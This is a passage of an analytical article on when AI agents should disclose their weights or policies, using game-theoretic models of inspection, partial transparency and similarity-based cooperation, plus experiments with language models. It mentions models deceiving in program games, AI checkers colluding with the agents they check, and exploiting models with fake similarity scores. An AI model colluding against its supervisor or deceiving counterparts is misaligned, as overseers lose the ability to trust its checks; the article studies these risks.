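Country 1 could offer 0.5, which even a strong country 2 would accept, and keep 0.5. Or it could offer 0.2, which only a weak country 2 would accept. It would keep 0.8 half the time and get 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from war the other half, for an average of 0.55. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer and sometimes fights a war that leaves both sides worse off than a better offer would have.

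A strong country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defenses. If an attack on that point would take another 0.2 from country 2, inspection would leave it with 0.3 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out. An earlier version of the work, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), draws the parallel with neural networks. If a network has no cleanly separated parts, showing all its weights to prove one thing may also expose information that others can exploit.

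Conditional disclosure solves the problem. Country 2's program admits the inspectors only if country 1's program commits to offering a strong country 2 a share of 0.6 and to not exploiting the weak point. When country 2 is strong, it then gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and country 1 gets 0.4 instead of 0.3.

In the sale, A and B could both commit to a price halfway between A's true cost and B's true limit, and disclose those numbers only to a program with the same commitment. They would then trade at 53. If B's program lacked this commitment, A's program would not disclose A's cost or trade.

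DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that arrangements like these can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as the others could hold it to without revealing their own private information. This includes every efficient outcome. They also give a version that depends on what programs do instead of requiring identical text. Like the program that Hutter describes, it has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking. A player can gain at most u((1 − ε)^−2 − 1) by departing from the plan, where u is the highest payoff anyone can get in the game. If ε is 1%, that is about 2% of u.

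The results depend on strong assumptions:

- Disclosures are verifiable, so A cannot prove a false cost.
- Commitments are binding, and each program can read the other's before disclosing anything.
- The players share a source of random numbers and agree on how likely each kind of private information is.
- The commitments cover every harmful use of what a player discloses. In the model, they govern only actions in the game itself, so a promise about the sale would not stop B from selling A's weights to a third party.

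DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems lack the necessary transparency and ability to commit. Lin and colleagues also see a need for practical safeguards when commitments depend on agents reading each other's programs, because language models have both cooperated and deceived in that setting.

B may also learn A's private information by reading the program that is supposed to protect it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for A's strategy from the code that holds its secrets, so that A can reveal only the strategy. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a secure computing environment and report only the agreed actions and permitted disclosures. The environment would erase its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

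A neural network's commitment may be spread across its weights rather than written down anywhere. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could recognize such commitments in each other unless their developers had coordinated in advance.

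## How much to reveal, and when it pays

The fifth premise of the argument against disclosure is that A loses more from exploitation than it gains from cooperation. Whether this is true depends on how likely each outcome is, which A can influence by choosing how much to reveal.

### A simple decision model

The following model is only an illustration, with invented probabilities and costs. Suppose that if A keeps its weights secret, both sides defect and A gets P, the payoff for mutual defection. If A reveals them, B cooperates with probability q, which gives A the payoff R for mutual cooperation. Otherwise B exploits A, which leaves A with S. Revealing beats secrecy when

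q(R − P) > (1 − q)(P − S).

In the data exchange, this is the earlier condition that exploitation must be less than twice as likely as cooperation, or q > 1/3.

B decides whether to look for a flaw, so q depends on B's costs and gains. Let K be the cost of a search, s the chance that it finds a flaw that works, and n the number of dealings in which B could use the flaw. Each use raises B's payoff from R to T, the payoff for exploiting the other side, so a search pays when

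n × s × (T − R) > K.

In the data exchange, T − R is 1. The table assumes that half of all searches succeed.

| Situation | Dealings | B's expected gain | Cost of search | Does searching pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 150 | 1,000 | No |
| Search ten times cheaper | 300 | 150 | 100 | Yes |
| Ten times as many dealings | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Twenty copies of the policy, 300 dealings each | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | Yes |

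A tenfold reduction in search effort is plausible, since attackers in simulated football needed about a tenth of the training when they could read the victim's activations. Copies also matter because B can search for a flaw once and then use it against every agent that runs the same network.

Even when searching is worthwhile for B, A may do better by revealing its weights than by keeping them secret. If the search fails, B can still check the agent, and its best response is to cooperate. So if B always searches, q is 1 − s, and A should reveal its weights if s is below 2/3. In the last three rows of the table, A expects ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 per dealing from revealing them, compared with 0 from secrecy. However, researchers found a serious weakness in every repaired Go network they attacked, so s may be close to 1 for a well-equipped counterpart. A is then safe only if searching isn't worth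 the effort for B.

Repeated dealings also give A's owner a chance to notice the exploitation. Suppose A and B deal 100 times, and A's owner will end the relationship after three losses. If B knows when the dealings will end, it does best by cooperating 97 times and using the flaw in the last three. B then gets 203 instead of 200, and A gets 191, far more than it would get from mutual defection. The flaw is worth only 3 to B however long the relationship lasts, so B would not give up 100 to look for it. This protection is weaker when many owners run the same network. If 100 owners run it and don't warn each other, B can gain 3 from each of them. With an even chance of finding the flaw, B can expect to gain 150, which is more than the 100 it gives up to search.

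The model's most important omission is losses worse than S. If A loses L instead of 1 when exploited, it should reveal its weights only if q is above L/(L + 2). This threshold is about 83% when L is 10 and 98% when L is 100. Losses could be this large if the same network also sets A's prices, or if B passes the weights on to others.

Secrecy may also be worth more than 0. If A could reveal less, for example by certifying a single fact, and still earn an average of w per dealing, full disclosure is better only when 3q − 1 > w. If w is 1.4, q must exceed 0.8. But secrecy is worth less than the model assumes if B can find a way to exploit A without the weights.

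### Paying to look

The model also lets B read A's policy for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* analyzes games in which one player can pay a fixed cost to learn what the other will do. In its main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her savings and Bobble makes $150,000. Alice expects it to defect, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither side gains anything.

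Bobble then shares some of the source code. For $7,000, Alice can now hire a programmer to run the system in isolation and find out what it will do. This creates an equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice runs the check five times in six and otherwise trusts the system blindly. In thousands of dollars, she expects

- 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 if she trusts blindly
- 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25 if she checks first.

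Bobble makes $25,000 by cooperating. It averages the same amount by defecting, which makes $150,000 one time in six. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior, and both do better than they did without the check.

A cheaper check would make Bobble defect less, but it wouldn't make Alice check more often. Her rate of five in six makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble's rate of defection is the cost of the check divided by $100,000, so a $1,000 check would lower it to 1%. Above $20,000, the check costs more than it could ever be worth to Alice, so she is in the same position as if she couldn't check.

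The paper proves a general version of this result for generalized trust games, in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the inspected player could openly commit to its best action. Except in some games with tied payoffs, if checking lowers the inspecting player's payoff by a small enough amount, it creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any that existed without checking. The players may not reach that equilibrium, however. In the savings example, there is still an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without checking.

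The data exchange is not a trust game in this sense, because if A simply commits to cooperating and B checks, B's best response is to defect. A therefore also needs some assurance about B. In Alice's case, only Alice needs assurance, because once she knows that the system will cooperate, she has nothing to gain by betraying Bobble.

In other games, being able to inspect the other player can make things worse. The inspected player never benefits in a zero-sum game, but in the following game from the paper, the inspecting player loses. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

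| | B plays U | B plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays L** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A plays R** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without inspection, A does better with L whatever B does, so B plays D and gets 2. If B can see A's choice for free, there is a second equilibrium in which A plays R, and B sees this and plays U, getting only 1. B would do better if A knew that B couldn't look.

Inspection can also hurt both sides. In another example, one player proposes a joint business that would make each player 100 if the partner agrees. The partner would then lock the profits behind a four-letter password. Guessing it is too risky for the first player, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison, so the two can safely cooperate. But if the first player can easily simulate the partner, it can learn the password and steal the money. The partner expects this and refuses to join, so neither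 makes the 100.

Of these models, this one comes closest to the problem with neural weights. The inspection that shows the counterpart what it needs to know to cooperate can also reveal the password, which it does not need, just as inspecting A's network can reveal a flaw.

The paper combines these dangers in a game where inspection works best at an intermediate price. Bob can choose the joint business or a guessing game rigged against Alice. If inspection is too expensive, Bob would choose the rigged game, so Alice refuses to play. If inspection is free, Alice would find Bob's password and steal from him, so Bob refuses. At a price of 101, Alice has reason to inspect to guard against the rigged game, but not for the theft alone, which would raise her payoff only from 100 to 200. In equilibrium, Alice inspects a quarter of the time and Bob almost always chooses the business. Alice's payoff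 averages about 100 and Bob's 75.

A's owner could similarly make an attack harder to find by letting B query the network through a metered service instead of giving B the file. B might need a few hundred queries to check how A will treat the messages B plans to send, whereas the cyclic attacker trained on about a million games against KataGo. A limit of a thousand queries would allow the check but prevent a search on that scale. This is an extrapolation from the password example. However, A's owner could recognize B's tests and answer them differently from real messages, and B could still develop an attack on a similar public model.

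*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* proves that deciding whether inspection will help is co-NP-hard for arbitrary games, so no method is likely to answer the question efficiently in every case. But if the payoffs have no special pattern and inspection uses few resources, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. All these results assume that inspection always predicts the other player's action correctly and that the inspected system cannot detect the inspection.

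### When a disclosure reveals nothing useful

Alice can discover the other player's exact action, but agents often learn less than that about each other. Kovařík and colleagues mention a related approach called game theory with translucent players. Each player settles on a plan and may then abandon it, but the other player has some chance of noticing the change.

In the data exchange, suppose both sides plan to cooperate. If B switches to defecting, A notices with probability t and defects as well. B therefore expects a payoff of 3(1 − t) from defecting and 2 from cooperating. A doesn't need to read B perfectly, because B has no reason to switch if t is above 1/3.

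This threshold matches the one in the decision model because a side that cooperates in the data exchange loses 1 and gives the other side 3. With the most common payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0), q would still have to exceed 1/3, but t would have to exceed 1/2.

If A never notices a switch, B has no reason to keep to the plan. Duclaux and colleagues generalize this point in a theorem on undetectable deviations, which are changes of action that the other player cannot see. In their model of partial transparency, each program receives a belief about the other program instead of its text. The belief assigns a probability to each program the other player might have submitted. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces. Under full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the program actually submitted, while under no transparency,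 every program produces the same belief.

A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action the player might prefer, there is another program that takes the preferred action on that belief and produces the same belief in the other player's program. The theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

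1. Take any pair of programs in equilibrium. Call A's action a and B's action b.
2. Choose any other action x for A. By assumption, A's owner could submit a different program that plays x and looks the same to B.
3. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays b.
4. A would therefore get the payoff for playing x against b. Since the original pair is in equilibrium, this cannot be more than A gets from playing a. So a is a best response to b.
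5. The same argument applies to B, so a and b form an equilibrium of the original game.
6. Conversely, any pure equilibrium of the original game survives when two programs that ignore what they see play it, just as it does under full transparency.

In the data exchange, cooperation is ruled out even if only one side can deviate undetectably. If only A can, steps 1 to 4 still apply, so A's action must be a best response to B's, and A defects. B gets −1 if it cooperates and at least 0 if it submits a program that always defects, so B defects too.

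The theorem shows that a disclosure's relevance matters more than its size. A's owner could publish a billion numbers about the network and earn no trust if a network that defects could have produced the same numbers. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the principle in contract economics that an extra signal can improve a contract only if it adds information about what the other party did.

B's ability to interpret A's weights file matters as much as A's willingness to share it. Two different networks never produce the same file, so a complete file technically rules out undetectable deviations. But if B's reader responds identically to a cooperative network and a treacherous one, B is no better off than if their files had been identical.

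### How much transparency cooperation needs

The theorem covers only the case where no useful information gets through. To study partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of the data exchange and eight programs. These included one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and DupocBot, which cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will. Four others chose their moves by running the opponent against simple test programs.

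With full transparency, the game has equilibria with complete cooperation, equilibria with complete defection, and one in which the players both cooperate 11 times in 18. The researchers simulated 1,000 populations with random starting shares of the eight programs, in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. All ended in complete cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one.

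The researchers then made each program uncertain about its opponent by spreading some of the probability in its belief over programs similar to the real one. They measured similarity by behavior in one version and by source code in another. A setting called caution determined how sure a program had to be to cooperate. With caution at 0.8, a program cooperated if it assigned at least 80% probability to opponents it would cooperate with.

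Transparency here is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits. At a transparency of 0.48, the signal supplies 1.44 bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice between three equally likely programs. The table gives the lowest transparency at which complete cooperation became an equilibrium.

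| Caution | Signal based on behavior | Signal based on source code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With caution at 0.8 and a signal based on behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 leads to mutual defection. At 0.48, complete cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

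Cooperation therefore does not always require full disclosure, though it does when an agent insists on certainty. A less cautious agent can cooperate with less transparency, but it makes more mistakes. A program that cooperates when it is only 50% sure is easier for a disguised defector to exploit.

The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other agents, because they depend partly on the rule of adding up probabilities. Two opponents that behave differently usually produce slightly different beliefs even at low transparency, so a program designed to recognize those differences could tell the opponents apart at much lower transparency. Some results also depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be. The table is based on one possible answer. Under the other, complete cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at high caution it also appears in separate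 ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues want to know how to prevent cooperation like this, because AI agents assigned to check each other's work could use it to collude. An owner who discloses a policy to win one counterpart's trust might therefore give other agents information that a supervisor doesn't want them to have.

### Revealing only a similarity score

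An agent could disclose much less than its program or a belief about it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies agents that see only one number, which measures how different their policies are. A mediator could supply the number, or the agents might be able to tell that their policies came from the same code base.

In the paper's main example, each owner chooses a threshold, and the agent cooperates if the difference it sees is no greater than the threshold. The difference between thresholds θ_A and θ_B is

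|θ_A − θ_B| + Z,

where Z is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. The payoffs are those of the data exchange with 1 added to each, which changes nobody's incentives, so the calculation here uses the original ones. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, neither agent ever sees a difference above 1, and both always cooperate.

Suppose B's owner tries to gain by lowering B's threshold to 1 − d, where d is at most 1/2. A now sees d + Z and cooperates with probability 1 − d. B sees a difference of the same kind but has a stricter threshold, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2d. B's expected payoff is

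3(1 − d) − (1 − 2d) = 2 − d.

B saves 2d by cooperating less often but loses 3d because A then cooperates less often too. B cannot become less cooperative without becoming less similar to A, so A can detect the deviation even though it sees only one noisy number.

The owners still have to coordinate on a threshold. Any value above 0 and up to 1 gives an equilibrium if both choose it, and both sides always defect if both thresholds are 0 or below. With full transparency, the Prisoner's Dilemma also has equilibria that are very unfair to one player. With similarity, the paper proves that the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff, for a broad class of symmetric games and reasonable measures of difference.

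The paper also proves that the right measure of difference can support every outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold it to. These are essentially the outcomes that full transparency can support. A signal with two values is enough, and the proof uses one that is 0 if the other player submitted exactly the agreed policy and 1 otherwise. Somebody has to examine the whole policy to produce this signal. If a mediator examines it, A keeps its weights from B but has to trust the mediator not to leak them or search them for flaws.

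Learning to use such a signal is harder than showing that an equilibrium exists. Two randomly initialized policies that each learned a best response to the other generally ended up defecting. Policies first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random policies reached partial cooperation.

### Language models and similarity

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models respond to similarity scores in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before each decision, the researchers told the model how similar it was to the other player, as a percentage from 0 to 100. They collected ten decisions from each model at each similarity level.

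Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then gradually fell to zero at 100% similarity. The oldest model, GPT-4o, chose fairly randomly at every level.

The models that cooperated mostly reasoned that the other player would probably make the same choice. In Kundu and colleagues' formal version of this reasoning, an agent considering a switch assumes that the other will make the same switch with probability b. In the data exchange, switching from mutual cooperation to defection then has an expected payoff of 3(1 − b), which is less than the payoff of 2 from mutual cooperation if b is above 1/3.

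This is the same formula as for translucent players, but the reasoning is more controversial. A translucent player's defection causes the other to respond, whereas here an agent's choice is only evidence of what a similar agent will choose, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a reason to cooperate. The dispute doesn't arise for the threshold agents, because changing B's policy directly changes the number A sees.

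A counterpart could use a similarity score to exploit such models. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were pure noise, and the benchmark used to calculate the score made little or no difference. Some models cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. When the models judged similarity themselves by reading the other's answers and reasoning, they cooperated much more consistently, but they systematically rated other models as highly similar to themselves. A counterpart that wanted A to cooperate might therefore need only to claim a high score or imitate A's style of reasoning.

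### Trust without cheap exploits

A useful signal would have to change whenever A's treatment of B changes, because otherwise the theorem on undetectable deviations applies. Ideally, it would reveal nothing else. In the data exchange, B mainly needs to know that A cooperates if B proves its own data are on the way and defects otherwise, not how A would respond to ten thousand strange messages. A's owner could try to reveal only this by putting a short, readable contract around a hidden network, or by giving cryptographic proofs of a few facts about the weights.

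Even a small signal can reveal a lot if B can ask for it repeatedly. For example, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018), in *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective*, describe a password checker that compares a guess with the password piece by piece and stops at the first mismatch. Its running time reveals how much of the guess was right, so an attacker could find a four-letter password in at most 4 × 26 = 104 guesses, instead of up to 456,976.

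A similarity score could leak information about A's policy in the same way. B could submit a series of policies, each with a small change, and see which changes raised the score. Adding noise would slow B down, and so would reporting only whether the score is above a threshold. But the number of bits revealed is not a reliable measure of the danger, since 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of ten thousand messages if each answer rules out half of those that remain. So the mediator would also need to limit how many policies B could compare with A's.

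The abrupt thresholds in the simulations suggest that A should reveal just enough to secure cooperation. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperation requires a transparency of 0.48, and that B's chance of exploiting A rises in proportion to transparency until it reaches 80% at full disclosure. Below 0.48, both sides defect and A gets 0. At 0.48, B's chance of exploiting A is 38.4%, so A expects 2 − 3 × 0.384, or about 0.85. With full disclosure, A expects 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4. If even the minimum needed for cooperation would give B a chance above 2/3, A should reveal nothing, because it would expect less than 0 from cooperating.

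Nobody knows whether neural agents would show this pattern, because none of these models includes a search for exploits in a network. The eight simulated programs are short and have no adversarial inputs to find, so greater transparency does not expose them to this kind of exploit. Each threshold agent is described by a single number. In the joint business, inspection always reveals the password for a known price, whereas a search for a flaw in a network may fail or cost far more than expected. Todorov and colleagues assume that each player has full access to the other's parameters and leave noisy transparency and certified properties to future work.

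An experiment could start to fill this gap by giving the same signal about a network to two counterparts, one trying to check the network and the other trying to beat it. If the first could predict the network's behavior from less information than the second needed to exploit it, the owner would have a range of disclosures that earn trust at little risk.
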